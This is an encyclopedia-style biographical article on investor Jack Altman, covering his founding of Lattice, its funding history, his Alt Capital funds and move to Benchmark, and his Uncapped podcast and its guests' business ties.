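# Jack Altman: Lattice, Alt Capital, Uncapped and Benchmark

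## How did Jack Altman start and run Lattice?

Jack Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor. In 2015 he co-founded Lattice, which sells human-resources (HR) software, and he ran it as chief executive until the start of 2024. He then invested through his own firm, Alt Capital, and in February 2026 became a general partner at Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. His older brother, Sam Altman, runs OpenAI.

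### Before Lattice

Altman graduated from Princeton with an economics degree in 2011 and spent a year at Gleacher & Company, a New York investment bank. He then moved to San Francisco and began buying small stakes in startups. The Org's *Jack Altman*, an online career profile, lists the home-buying company Opendoor and the freight company Flexport among them. Altman became vice-president of business development at Teespring, a fast-growing e-commerce company, and that job led to Lattice.

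Altman had a background in corporate finance and business development, according to Kaji in *Jack Altman on the transition going from building a Unicorn with Lattice*, and Lattice's other founder, Eric Koslow, was the engineer of the two. *Lattice*, a profile of the company by Bello and Maini (2024) for the investment firm Contrary, describes Altman as a lead developer at Teespring, which looks like a mistake.

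### From goals to reviews

Altman and Koslow quit Teespring before they had settled on a product. "We just knew we wanted to start a company," Altman said in an interview that Bello and Maini quote. They could draw on a problem they had seen at Teespring, which had grown without any regular way for staff to give feedback, discuss pay or see where their careers were heading, and people were unhappy. Y Combinator, which gives new startups a little money and a few months of coaching, accepted the company into its Winter 2016 batch, according to Y Combinator's directory entry, *Lattice*.

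Lattice's first product was a tool for setting goals using "objectives and key results", or OKRs. In this method, a company states an objective, attaches a few measurable results to it, and has each team set goals that fit. Interest looked strong at first. When Altman posted the tool on Product Hunt, a site for sharing new products, or emailed company heads, chief executives with 100 or 200 staff would reply that they needed it.

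Customers then stopped using the tool. In October 2023, Altman said on the technology podcast Future Around & Find Out that keeping them active took Lattice too much effort. He told another interviewer that goals are a real problem for companies, but "software is not a good solution to every problem". He was more critical of himself in *A chat with Jack Altman, Cofounder & CEO of Lattice*, a written exchange with the blogger Sar. Some of the early users were friends who had to persuade their own teams to try the tool, and Altman had mistaken their support for demand. He wrote that founders listen to the market with "happy ears" and should assume that nobody really wants the product until the evidence is overwhelming.

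So the founders went back to the HR managers they had got to know and asked what else they used and what they were missing. The managers kept naming performance reviews. This time, before building anything, Altman and Koslow showed customers a storyboard of design mockups, with the steps of a review and the way colleagues would comment on each other. Customers signed annual contracts based on the mockups, which had never happened with the goals tool. Altman puts the change at eight months, nine months or a year after the start, depending on the interview, which places it in 2016.

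All of this is Altman's own account, told years later, though his versions agree on everything except the number of months. According to Bello and Maini, Lattice raised its first outside round on the goals tool, the product that was failing. Investors had also misread the early interest, or had backed the founders regardless of it. A customer signing a one-year contract was a better test of demand. Goal-setting survived as a feature, and in March 2022 Lattice released an OKR module again, this time for customers who already had the rest of the product.

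### What the software does

The buyer is usually the head of HR at a mid-sized company, but all employees use the software. HR staff set up a review cycle and decide how often it runs. Managers gather comments from an employee's colleagues and write the assessment. Between cycles, they use Lattice for one-to-one meetings and quick feedback. Employees can ask colleagues for feedback, answer short questions about progress and morale, and receive public praise that also appears in Slack, the workplace chat program. Altman said in Bloomberg's *Tiger Global Leads Lattice Funding Round at $1 Billion Valuation* (2021) that employees had historically dreaded reviews more than anything else at work. Lattice responded by making feedback more frequent, so that less of it arrived at once.

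Lattice added staff surveys in 2018, career-planning tools in 2020 and pay management in 2022. According to Altman, Lattice's second product mattered most to the business. With reviews and surveys in one system, an HR team could check whether its best performers were unhappy. Lattice also found it much cheaper to sell a second product to an existing customer than a first product to a new one, and customers with two products were more likely to stay. Before approving a new product, Altman asked whether it could be "a line item at nearly every company in five years".

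In January 2024 Lattice charged $11 per employee per month for reviews and goals together, and $4 more for each of two add-ons, surveys and career planning. At those prices, a company of 300 people would pay about $68,000 a year for all four.

### How investors paid for it

Lattice funded its growth with venture capital. A venture fund is a pool of money, usually run for about ten years, that buys shares in young private companies. Most of the money comes from limited partners, who are outside investors such as university endowments. They commit a sum at the start and pay it in installments when the fund makes capital calls. General partners choose the investments and share in the profits. A startup sells shares in successive rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. In each round, a lead investor normally negotiates the price.

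Thrive Capital, a New York firm, led Lattice's seed round in 2016 and its Series A a year later, according to Lattice's *Raising our Series A* (2017). Miles Grimshaw, who had met Altman at Y Combinator in 2015, was the investor behind both rounds, according to Invest Like The Best's *Building and Investing in Lattice*. Grimshaw later moved from Thrive to Benchmark and kept his seat on Lattice's board, so Altman had a working relationship with someone at Benchmark years before he joined the firm.

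In the Series C, investors put in $25 million at a valuation of roughly $200 million, which is the price for the whole company implied by what they paid for their part. If the valuation includes the new $25 million, they got about an eighth of the company.

| Round | Announcement | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2016 | about $3 million | Thrive Capital | – |
| Series A | 31 July 2017 | $6.4 million | Thrive Capital | – |
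| Series B | 26 April 2019 | $15 million | Shasta Ventures | – |
| Series C | 10 October 2019 | $25 million | Tiger Global | about $200 million |
| Series D | 14 July 2020 | $45 million | Tiger Global | $400–450 million |
| Series E | 23 March 2021 | $60 million | Tiger Global | $1 billion |
| Series F | 18 January 2022 | $175 million | Thrive Capital, Elad Gil, Tiger Global, Dragoneer | $3 billion |

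The seed figure is the $329.3 million total that Bello and Maini give, minus the later rounds. Heles reported that Altman gave the Series C valuation to the news site TechCrunch. Global Corporate Venturing repeats TechCrunch's Series D valuation of $400 million, but a Lattice representative told Bloomberg it was $450 million. Bello and Maini name Dragoneer as the only leader of the last round, but *Lattice Triples Valuation to $3 Billion With Series F Round* (2022), from Cooley, the law firm that advised Lattice on the deal, names all four leaders.

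Lattice struggled to raise money at first. Its Series B came nearly 21 months after its Series A, and Bartlett, in *Jack Altman on Founding Lattice ($3B), Motivating Employees and Growing up*, describes it as Altman's worst fundraise. By then the company had more than 1,000 customers, according to Altman (2019) in *Lattice Raises $15 Million Series B From Shasta Ventures*. Lattice raised later rounds easily. When it announced its Series E, Lattice (2021) said that it was profitable and still had money left from earlier rounds. It raised another $175 million within ten months of that announcement.

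Lattice's valuation rose fifteenfold between its Series C and Series F, while its customer count grew about 2.6 times, from 1,400 (Lattice, 2019) to about 3,700 (Lattice, 2022). The company's valuation per customer was therefore between five and six times as high. Larger customers buying more products would account for some of that increase. The rest was a bet on growth, which Altman expected because he thought power was passing from employers to employees, so companies would have to spend more on keeping their staff content.

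### Altman as chief executive

In the early days, Altman held that only building software and talking to customers created value. Other work, such as press interviews, partnerships and chats with investors, was tempting because it sounded sensible. In First Round Review's *Lessons in leadership*, he said the informality of a small team had turned into confusion as the staff grew into the hundreds, so he had to become more directive and set firmer limits on who did what. He also spent heavily on articles and interviews for HR people, aiming to build "a media company inside of Lattice", but admitted to Sar that he would never know for sure whether the spending paid off.

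Lattice sold advice on treating staff well, so its own policies also served as advertising. Russell (2019) reported on its miscarriage leave in the San Francisco Chronicle article *Miscarriage leave, a benefit no one wants to use, on the rise*. The advocacy group Live Action, drawing on the Chronicle, says employees got five paid days, separate from sick and bereavement leave, and could take more if they needed it. They didn't need a doctor's note. Both men and women could take the leave.

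Lattice also invested in companies started by former employees. Its Invest In Your People Fund offered up to $100,000 to people who had stayed at least three years, parted on good terms and started a company within twelve months. At the default valuation of $5 million, $100,000 bought 2% of the new company. The founders began the scheme in 2020, and the HR news site HRKatha, citing Inc. magazine, reported that two people had used it, one for a marketing firm and one for a data company. With so few takers, it cost Lattice very little, and it was a good selling point in recruiting. In his book *People Strategy*, which reached the Wall Street Journal's bestseller list in April 2021, Altman argued more generally that a strong culture gives a company an edge over its competitors.

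When the pandemic began in 2020, Altman feared that nobody would buy software again, and Lattice laid off about 5% of its staff, fewer than 15 people, according to *Farewell, Lattice* by former employee Rangnekar. The fear proved wrong within months. Managers who no longer saw their teams in person needed another way to give feedback, and Lattice (2020) reported 1,900 customers that July. The staff grew from around 175 to more than 700.

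In January 2023 Lattice laid off 105 people, about 15% of its workforce, according to TechTarget's *HR tech companies' layoffs reveal hard facts*. In a post to employees, Altman wrote that low interest rates had set off a hiring boom, which had made Lattice's growth soar, but customers were now slowing their hiring and spending to save cash. Revenue had grown fivefold since the start of the pandemic, but costs had grown more because the company had expected a pace of growth that "now looks unlikely". He added that the decision was particularly hard for a company "whose mission is to make work meaningful".

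The downturn forced Lattice to slow its growth, but the size of the cut also reflects hiring decisions made under Altman. Lattice grew from 485 employees when it announced the Series F to roughly 700 a year later, adding more than 200 people while the market was turning. By October 2023 he was saying that power had shifted partly back towards employers. His last big project as chief executive was a central database of employee records, with holiday tracking and onboarding built around it. It was meant to replace some of the ten or more separate HR products that a mid-sized company might use.

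### The handover

Altman stopped running Lattice on 2 January 2024, when Sarah Franklin became chief executive and he became executive chair. An executive chair heads the board and keeps a working role but no longer runs the company. Altman (2023) had announced the change in *The Next Chapter* on 12 December 2023. Axios' *Lattice names Cheryl Sanclemente as first chief communications officer* (2024) dates the succession to December, when it was announced, but Franklin (2024), in *A New Chapter Begins at Lattice*, wrote to employees on 2 January as she took up the job. She had spent 15 years at the software company Salesforce, where she had run all of its marketing.

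Altman said he was leaving because he no longer loved the work enough. He wrote that people become world-class at a job only when it hardly feels like work, and that Lattice, which by then had 550 employees, deserved someone who loved running "a company of many hundreds of people". Bello and Maini quote him saying he wanted to return to his "first love", the earliest stages of building a company. Koslow had already left in May 2022 to start another company. Altman's explanation fits what he did next, but he also left after a year of cutbacks, during which the job had become much less pleasant.

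It is uncertain whether Altman still chairs Lattice. The Org lists him as "Co-Founder & Chairman", but the profile's text still calls him chief executive and gives Lattice 150 employees, so it is weak evidence for 2026. *Lattice Promotes Sophie Roberts to Chief Product and Technology Officer* (Morris, 2026) is clearer evidence of Franklin's position, naming Franklin as chief executive in September 2026.

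Franklin was therefore running Lattice during its best-known embarrassment, which headlines tied to the Altman name. On 9 July 2024, Franklin (2024) announced in *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment* that Lattice would give AI "digital workers" employee records, goals, a manager and a place on the organisation chart. Critics on LinkedIn replied that this insulted the human staff. The company dropped the plan after three days, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI 'workers'*.

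## What was Alt Capital, and why did Altman leave it for Benchmark?

Altman launched Alt Capital, a venture firm, about a month after Franklin took over at Lattice. He raised $150 million for it in February 2024 and about $275 million more in September 2025. Five months later he left for Benchmark, and the investors in the second fund apparently kept the money they had promised.

### Investing on the side

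Altman had been investing in startups since moving to San Francisco. Before Lattice he worked with Sam Altman at Hydrazine Capital, a venture firm, and The Information's *Jack Altman Is Ready for His Spotlight* (2024) describes him as having learned investing from his older brother. While running Lattice, he kept investing part-time through two funds called Altman Capital, which put about $100 million into roughly 100 deals. Sam Altman took part in some of the deals.

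That works out at $1 million per deal, which usually buys a small stake and little say in how the company is run. Altman's best-known investments date from these years: the design-software company Figma, the payroll and HR software company Rippling, and the two he had backed early on, Flexport and Opendoor. Pulse 2.0's *Jack Altman’s Alt Capital Closes $150 Million Fund* also lists Product Hunt, the site where he had launched Lattice's goals tool.

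### Two funds and an accelerator

Altman announced Fund I on 1 February 2024. "Working with startups has never felt like work to me," he wrote in a statement quoted by Pulse 2.0. He had given a similar reason for leaving Lattice.

According to The Information's *Alt Capital Raises $150 Million Fund* (2024), Altman planned to use the new fund to lead or co-lead investments in startups right after they incorporated, mostly in business software, including AI. Lead investors often join the board, so he could no longer divide his time among a hundred companies. He was the only partner at first, and Bala Chandrasekaran and Vivek Katara joined him later. Max, a third Altman brother, had worked as an investor at the firm but left to raise his own fund.

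In the spring of 2024 Alt Capital also opened an accelerator called Generate, a short program for new companies building AI software for businesses. According to Microsoft's *Partnering with Alt Capital to Support Early-Stage B2B AI Startups*, each startup got $250,000 from Alt Capital and up to $350,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also gave the startups preferred access to clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run large AI models. Applications closed on 5 May and the program began on 27 May, with events to introduce the founders to customers, recruits and investors.

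Alt Capital paid its $250,000 up front and would receive shares at the price set in the startup's next proper funding round, with no upper limit on that price. The money would buy about 2.5% of a startup valued at $10 million in that round, or about 0.5% of one valued at $50 million. The agreement also let Alt Capital claim any better terms the startup offered another investor in the meantime. Founders tend to like this kind of deal because they give up less of the company if its value rises quickly.

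Sam Altman advised Generate and spoke to its founders. A program for AI startups was bound to benefit from having the head of OpenAI as a speaker, though The Information suggested that same April that good returns would give Jack Altman some distance from his famous surname. The Microsoft arrangement depended less on family ties, since nine other investors and accelerators had the same access to Microsoft's chips, including Y Combinator and Elad Gil, who had co-led Lattice's last round.

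Fund II followed in September 2025. Altman told the Wall Street Journal that he had raised it in a week, according to People Matters' *Jack Altman, Lattice co-founder, secures $275M for early-stage investments*. Sultanli (2025) specifies in *Jack Altman Launches $275 Million VC Fund* that the commitments came in within a week but the whole process took a month. The limited partners included the University of Michigan and two firms that specialise in backing venture funds, TrueBridge Capital Partners and Cendana Capital. Cendana's founder, Michael Kim, praised Altman as an experienced leader whom many founders wanted to work with.

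### Which companies belong to which fund

Sources number these funds differently, mostly because only some count the two Altman Capital funds. Bloomberg Law's *Jack Altman Raises $150 Million Venture Fund for Startups* (2024) includes them and describes the $150 million fund as the third of its kind. Sourcery's *Jack Altman Hits 100x Growth w/ Uncapped* also includes them and labels it "fund III". Kaji calls the same fund a debut, and Altman seems to count it as the first too, since he named the next one Alt Cap II.

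The Information reported that the $150 million was nearly double the size of the fund Altman raised in 2021. That fund was therefore between $75 million and $80 million, which leaves only about $20 million for the one before it.

| Fund | Announced | Size | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman Capital (two funds) | the second in 2021 | about $100 million together | about 100 deals | about $1 million |
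| Alt Capital Fund I | February 2024 | $150 million | 20 to 25 | $6–7.5 million |
| Alt Capital Fund II | September 2025 | about $275 million | about 20 planned | about $14 million |

The averages are simple divisions that don't account for fees or the money a fund holds back for later rounds, so the first checks would have been smaller.

Published counts of Alt Capital's companies range from 20 to 52. The count of about 20 comes from September 2025 reports on Fund II and covers only Fund I. Sourcery gives 25, described in one place as the number already backed and in another as the target. The higher counts probably include companies from the Altman Capital years. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an entry in an investor database, lists 114 investments over Altman's whole career, about the total of the earlier deals and Fund I combined.

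The same confusion affects Altman's best-known investments. DevStyler, a technology news site, writes that he backed Rippling at Alt Capital, but The Information counts Rippling among the investments he made before raising Fund I. Kaji also lists Figma, Rippling, Writer and Vanta as Altman's investments, and Antares, David AI, Legora and Owner as Alt Capital's. Figma and Rippling are therefore evidence about how well Altman picks companies, but not about how well Alt Capital did.

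### What Alt Capital bought

Fund I wrote checks of $1 million to $12 million in seed and Series A rounds, according to Sourcery. By September 2025 Altman sat on the boards of five of its companies. Most of them sold AI products for a particular job. Rogo makes AI for finance workers, Retell lets companies build voice agents that handle phone calls, and David AI supplies voice data. Antares, an exception, is developing nuclear fission power. Altman did not invest in the companies that train large general models, although he expected them to become "ridiculously big".

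Over the two years he moved towards later and more expensive rounds. He had planned to use Fund I to invest in startups right after they incorporated. For Fund II he wanted to lead more Series A rounds, mainly in startups using AI to rebuild software that companies already buy. By then, Sultanli reports, he was investing at valuations of several hundred million dollars, in some cases above 100 times annual revenue. Altman argued that such prices would look reasonable in hindsight if AI turned out to matter as much as the internet or cloud computing had. He worried more about competition. Many markets had five, eight or even twenty near-identical startups, and in the past one had usually become the leader, with another in second place and the rest behind.

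Two companies from Fund I rose in value especially fast. Owner, which makes software that helps restaurants sell online, went from a valuation of $200 million in 2024 to $1 billion in 2025. Legora, whose AI helps lawyers review, research and draft documents, reached a valuation of $675 million less than a year after Alt Capital took part in its Series A, and was valued at $5.55 billion in March 2026.

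These are paper values, because nobody has offered most of the shares for sale at those prices. They also overstate the gain for earlier shareholders, because part of each increase is new money going into the company. Limited partners get cash back only after an exit, when another company buys the startup or its shares start trading on a stock exchange. Sultanli reports that Alt Capital had not had an exit as of September 2025. Still, the returns could become large for a fund of this size. Every 1% of Legora would be worth about $55 million at the March 2026 valuation, more than a third of what Fund I raised.

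### How large should a fund be?

A larger fund needs larger successes. Josh Kopelman, founder of the seed investor First Round Capital, made this point to Altman on the podcast Uncapped with what he called the "venture arrogance score". Suppose a fund aims to triple its money and owns 10% of each of its companies when they exit. A $150 million fund must bring in $450 million, so its companies must be worth $4.5 billion in total at exit. The total rises to $8.25 billion for a $275 million fund and $210 billion for a $7 billion fund.

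The real hurdle is higher because fees reduce the money the fund can invest, and the general partners keep part of the profit. In practice, most of the total also has to come from one or two companies, because most startups return little. Kopelman argues that there are too few exits on that scale to supply all the giant funds, so it is arrogant for a firm to plan on catching so many of them.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz manages about $45 billion, told Altman nearly the opposite. He thinks venture capital is turning into a barbell, where very small firms can win by specialising and very large ones by offering startups help with hiring, distribution and access that nobody else can match. In his view, mid-sized firms have neither advantage, so "the middle is not there". Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, another very large firm, addressed the arithmetic more directly in an interview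 with Sourcery. He expects more companies to reach a trillion dollars, which would let even a huge fund find big enough exits.

Altman saw some merit in both arguments but rejected the idea that the middle was doomed. He told Sourcery that a founder raising a Series A or B picks a partner they like, a brand they trust, a team that can help and a price that works. "I don't know if the founder cares" how large the fund is, he said. This is a fair reply to Andreessen, at least for early rounds, where a few million dollars is enough and any of these firms can pay it. But a larger fund can more easily afford a higher price, which weakens his argument. He also doesn't answer Kopelman's point. A fund's limited partners have to care about its size, and by raising $275 million Altman had nearly doubled the exits he needed.

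### The move to Benchmark

Benchmark announced on 17 February 2026 that Altman was joining as a general partner. Its general partners all get an equal share of the profit, as Fortune's *Scott Belsky is no longer a full partner with Benchmark* (2016) explains, while at many venture firms the founders or senior partners keep more and have the last word. In the letter announcing Altman's arrival, the firm described a small group with "the same authority, responsibility, and singular mission". The arrangement doesn't suit everyone. Scott Belsky, who like Altman had founded and run a software company, gave up his general partnership after seven months.

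Benchmark needed more partners. Its partnership had shrunk to three by the summer of 2025, according to *Big Wins for Two of Venture's Most Envied Firms* (Renbarger and Newcomer, 2026). Miles Grimshaw, Lattice's first big backer, had returned to Thrive. Victor Lazarte had left to raise his own fund, and Sarah Tavel had moved to a lesser role as venture partner. Benchmark hired Everett Randle from the venture firm Kleiner Perkins in October, and Altman's arrival brought the number of partners back to five.

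Benchmark's welcome letter, which DevStyler quotes at length, gives more personal reasons. The partners had known Altman since he founded Lattice, and they admired his openness with staff during the turbulence of 2020. They had also asked founders about him, one of whom said, "I call Jack first to work through the toughest problems." A welcome letter is unlikely to include criticism, but the quote suggests that Benchmark hired Altman to help companies after investing in them as well as to choose them.

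Renbarger and Newcomer suggest another advantage that the letter leaves out. Benchmark had no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, and so no close ally among the companies that train the leading models. Such an ally might buy Benchmark's startups or give it early hints of where the technology was going. Benchmark then hired Altman, whose brother is OpenAI's chief executive. The journalists don't show that the connection has brought Benchmark anything.

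Altman called his two years as a full-time investor "the most rewarding of my career" (Chowdhry, 2026, *Jack Altman Joins Benchmark As General Partner*) and wrote that he admired how Benchmark's partners think. That doesn't quite explain why he gave up his own firm so soon after raising $275 million for it. Lack of money wasn't the problem. His list of what founders look for suggests a possible answer. He could be a partner whom founders liked at Alt Capital, but Benchmark had a far stronger brand and experienced equals to argue with. Benchmark also had strong returns; Renbarger and Newcomer cite a Bloomberg report that its 2020 fund was worth more than ten times what investors had put in.

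Altman took his investment team with him to Benchmark and kept his board seats at the companies he had already backed. His colleagues' new roles were unclear from the first reports, but none became a general partner, since Altman was the fifth and last person listed as one. Renbarger and Newcomer wrote that Benchmark was "apparently" absorbing all of Alt Capital, while TechCrunch called Alt Capital's future unclear.

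Bloomberg was more definite about Fund II, reporting that it had not collected any capital from its investors and would make no new investments. If the fund had made no capital call in the five months since September, Altman had no money to return and could drop it without selling any shares. Fund I, however, owns stakes in Owner, Legora and other companies, and somebody has to manage those stakes until the companies exit, which could take years.

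### First months at Benchmark

Altman's first reported deal at Benchmark came in May 2026, when the firm led a $50 million Series B in Monaco, a sales-software company. He joined its board, according to TechRound. Monaco had launched publicly only three months earlier with $35 million in funding. Its software finds potential customers for a startup, contacts them, records what was said and moves the sale along. AI agents do much of the work that junior salespeople do by hand. The product is meant to replace the customer database and the separate tools around it. Human sales experts help each new customer get started.

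In its announcement, Monaco (2026) said it had signed up hundreds of customers during a public test, but gave no revenue figure. Altman, a lead investor in the company, said in the same release that "the future of sales will be defined by Monaco". The company fits almost exactly the plan he had described for Fund II, which was to back startups using AI to rebuild software that businesses already pay for.

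Monaco also names Alt Cap among its backers, so Altman had probably invested in the company before he joined Benchmark, most likely from Fund I if Fund II never collected any money. Investors often put more into companies they already know because it involves less guesswork. Since Altman probably already knew Monaco, his first deal at Benchmark is little evidence of whether the new firm has widened his choice of companies.

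Benchmark had raised $2 billion by early June, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dina (2026), *Benchmark breaks its own rule with a $2bn raise*. For more than twenty years, it had kept its funds to around $425 million and bought about 20% of each young company it backed. Now it had $750 million for early-stage deals and $1.25 billion for its first growth fund, which invests in more mature companies. Dina suggests that the old limit had probably kept Benchmark from investing in companies that train large AI models, which can raise hundreds of millions of dollars in a single round.

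By Kopelman's arithmetic, the old limit made it easier for Benchmark to triple a fund. With 20% of each company, Benchmark could triple a $425 million fund on about $6.4 billion of exits, less than Altman would have needed to triple the smaller Fund II with 10% stakes. The $750 million fund needs $11.25 billion, and more if later rounds shrink Benchmark's stakes before the companies exit. Divided equally among five general partners, that fund comes to $150 million each, the amount Altman raised for Fund I.

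## What is the Uncapped podcast, and what does it do for Altman?

Uncapped is an interview podcast that Altman started in March 2025, about a year after he announced Alt Capital's first fund. He usually talks to one guest at a time, most often another investor or a technology founder, about how that person works. The podcast has let him talk at length with people he wanted to learn from, including two limited partners in his second fund and the partners of the firm he later joined.

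### Format and guests

The first guest, on 13 March 2025, was Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia. By 10 June 2026, the feed for Alt Capital's *Uncapped with Jack Altman* listed 52 episodes. They last between 35 and 100 minutes and average about 54. Altman released an episode roughly every eight days in 2025, then slowed to one every eleven days in the first half of 2026, when he changed firms.

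Judging by episode titles and descriptions, 27 episodes are with guests whose main job is investing, 18 with founders or executives of companies, and two with limited partners. The remaining five are with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the communications adviser Lulu Cheng Meservey, the entrepreneur and writer Balaji Srinivasan, the former Twitter executive Ali Rowghani, and Alex Pall of the pop duo The Chainsmokers. Some guests fit more than one group. Trae Stephens, for example, co-founded the defense company Anduril, but he counts as an investor here because the episode title introduces him as a partner at Founders Fund.

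The investors come from a fairly small group of firms. Six firms account for 15 of the 27 episodes. Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and Khosla Ventures supplied guests for three each, and Benchmark, Y Combinator and the New York seed investor BoxGroup for two each. Altman interviewed Roelof Botha, then the head of Sequoia, in October 2025, and eight weeks later he interviewed the two partners who had taken over from Botha.

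Company guests became more common after Altman joined Benchmark. They appear in six of the 11 episodes since then, compared with 12 of the first 41. Eleven episodes are too few to tell whether he changed the show on purpose.

### What Altman wanted from it

Altman told Sourcery that the podcast began as a side project with no formal strategy and was "a good excuse to meet interesting people". He said that having the cameras on also let him "just grill" guests with questions that would be "super awkward" over coffee.

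The chapter lists show what he meant. Altman asked Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins how often the firm hopes to win the deals it competes for. He and Greg Rosen of BoxGroup discussed how investors should check where their time goes, and he and Peter Fenton of Benchmark discussed how investors can convince founders to choose them. These are questions a working investor would ask, and the guests often competed with Altman for the same startups.

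Altman's interview with Dan Feder on 24 June 2025 was especially relevant to his own business, because Feder leads venture capital investing for the University of Michigan's endowment. They spent 48 minutes discussing how endowments choose fund managers, whether they back individuals or firms, and how they compare small funds with large ones. About three months later, Altman announced Fund II with the university among its limited partners. The dates don't show that the interview led to the investment, but few fund managers get to question an endowment investor at such length about how endowments decide.

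Altman said he learned from the investors that they all "practice the craft in wildly different ways". For every successful person who recommended a strategy, another recommended the opposite. He took this as permission to run Alt Capital the way that suited him, and said he wasn't looking for advice to dictate what he did.

Altman said he usually learned more from founders than from investors, because founders know one area deeply while investors know a little about many. He paid less attention to founders' arguments than to how they talked about their companies, and looked for obsession and clarity. Adam Guild of Owner, who had already impressed him in this way, was the first founder he had invested in who appeared on the show. Altman wrote in the episode notes that working with Guild helped him realize he wanted to do venture "for the rest of my career".

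Judging founders by how they talk is risky because a founder can be obsessed and clear but still wrong. Altman knew this risk from Lattice, where he had mistaken friends' enthusiasm for demand. Interviews also favor people who speak well, and they don't show an investor whether customers keep using the product.

### Guests he does business with

At least 12 episodes have a guest with a business connection to Altman, past, present or soon to come.

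| Guest | Episode date | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Guild, Owner | 1 April 2025 | Alt Capital investment; Altman sits on the board |
| Elad Gil | 10 April 2025 | Co-led Lattice's last round |
| Jordan Bramble, Antares | 29 May 2025 | Alt Capital investment |
| Dan Feder, University of Michigan | 24 June 2025 | Limited partner in Fund II |
| Christina Cacioppo, Vanta | 16 July 2025 | Investment by Altman |
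| Peter Fenton, Benchmark | 23 July 2025 | Altman's partner from February 2026 |
| Vince Hankes, Thrive Capital | 8 October 2025 | Sits on Lattice's board |
| Dylan Field, Figma | 5 November 2025 | Investment by Altman before Alt Capital |
| Mel Williams, TrueBridge | 25 November 2025 | Limited partner in Fund II |
| Four Benchmark partners | 4 February 2026 | Altman's partners from later that month |
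| Bret Taylor, Sierra | 19 February 2026 | Benchmark investment |
| Max Junestrand, Legora | 12 March 2026 | Alt Capital and Benchmark investment |

Sam Altman's episode brings the total to 13, a quarter of the show's episodes. The total would be higher if it included guests with looser connections, such as Brad Lightcap, who appeared in April 2026 and worked for Altman's brother as OpenAI's chief operating officer.

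In the February episode, Benchmark's partners explained why they had kept the firm small and shared its profits equally. Benchmark announced 13 days later that Altman was joining. The two sides were presumably well into their talks by the time of the episode, but the episode notes don't mention the talks and describe Everett Randle as the firm's newest general partner. The notes had linked to Alt Capital's website since the previous July, but from this episode on they linked to the show's own site. The feed still listed Alt Capital as its owner in June 2026.

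Benchmark has been part of the show since then. Taylor's episode came out two days after the announcement, and his customer-service company, Sierra, is one of Fenton's investments. The notes for the Legora interview link to the X accounts of Altman, the guest and Chetan Puttagunta, the Benchmark partner who works with Legora, so Puttagunta probably joined Altman for the interview.

This leaves Uncapped open to the criticism that it is marketing presented as journalism. An investor who owns part of a guest's company benefits if the guest comes across well, and one who hopes to share deals with a guest's firm has good reason to stay friendly. Altman doesn't claim to be a neutral interviewer. The feed describes the show as "conversations with people I admire about things I'm genuinely interested in".

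He is less consistent about disclosing his financial ties. The episode notes include his seat on Owner's board and TrueBridge's backing of Alt Capital. But the notes for Antares, Vanta, Figma and Legora describe the companies at length and omit his investments in them. He may mention these investments in the recordings, but someone using the notes to decide whether to listen wouldn't know about them.

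The guests get publicity too. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published two of the interviews on its own website. One is Andreessen and Altman (2025), *Marc Andreessen & Jack Altman*, which still describes Altman as the chief executive of Lattice, 17 months after he stepped down. The other, a16z's *Ben Horowitz on Raising a New Fund and How Venture Firms Scale*, features Andreessen's co-founder and is labelled a "feed drop", meaning an episode borrowed from another show. Investors have reason to want such exposure because good founders can often choose whose money to take. Altman's interview with Martin Casado, another a16z partner, opened with the importance of media for venture firms. He and Sarah Guo of the investment firm Conviction discussed whether a strong brand causes good returns or is only correlated with them.

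Altman's account of the show as a way to learn is compatible with this criticism, since he can be curious about how Benchmark works and also gain from getting to know its partners. A host who does the same job as his guests knows which details to ask for, and the show has recorded real disagreements, such as the one between Josh Kopelman and Marc Andreessen over fund size. Uncapped is therefore a good source for what its guests believe, or want others to think they believe, but a much weaker one for whether they are right, because nobody on the show has much reason to challenge them.

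### The Sam Altman episode

The show's best-known claim came from Altman's brother, Sam Altman. In the episode of 17 June 2025, he said that Meta had made "giant offers" to many people at OpenAI, with signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. He said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far, and argued that a company that recruits with huge guaranteed sums rather than its mission won't build a good culture.

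Meta had just agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, and had hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. The chapter on this news takes up about seven of the episode's 37 minutes. The rest covers scientific discovery, humanoid robots, superintelligence, a possible OpenAI device and the brothers themselves.

Reuters, CNBC and TechCrunch reported the $100 million figure within about a day, attributing it to Sam Altman. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, responded on CNBC a few days later. He agreed that the market for AI researchers was like nothing he had seen before, but said Sam Altman had neglected to mention that OpenAI was making counter-offers. The Verge then reported on a staff meeting at which Bosworth called Sam Altman dishonest. Bosworth said that only a few people being hired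 for senior posts could get that much, and that the money was a package with several parts, not a signing bonus.

The statement that none of OpenAI's best people had left was soon out of date. About a week after the episode, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office. Beyer confirmed the move on X but said it was "fake news" that the three had received $100 million signing bonuses. On 30 June, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a list of new hires that included seven more people from OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Shengjia Zhao. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT, and in July Zuckerberg made him chief scientist of the new group.

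So Meta was clearly offering some OpenAI researchers extraordinary sums, as Bosworth partly conceded in his answer. Sam Altman's specific claim is much less certain. He didn't say how many people had received such offers, how the money was split between cash and shares, or over how many years Meta would pay it. He also had an interest in the story, because it made Meta look desperate and OpenAI's staff look loyal, and it might make a researcher with a smaller offer feel undervalued.

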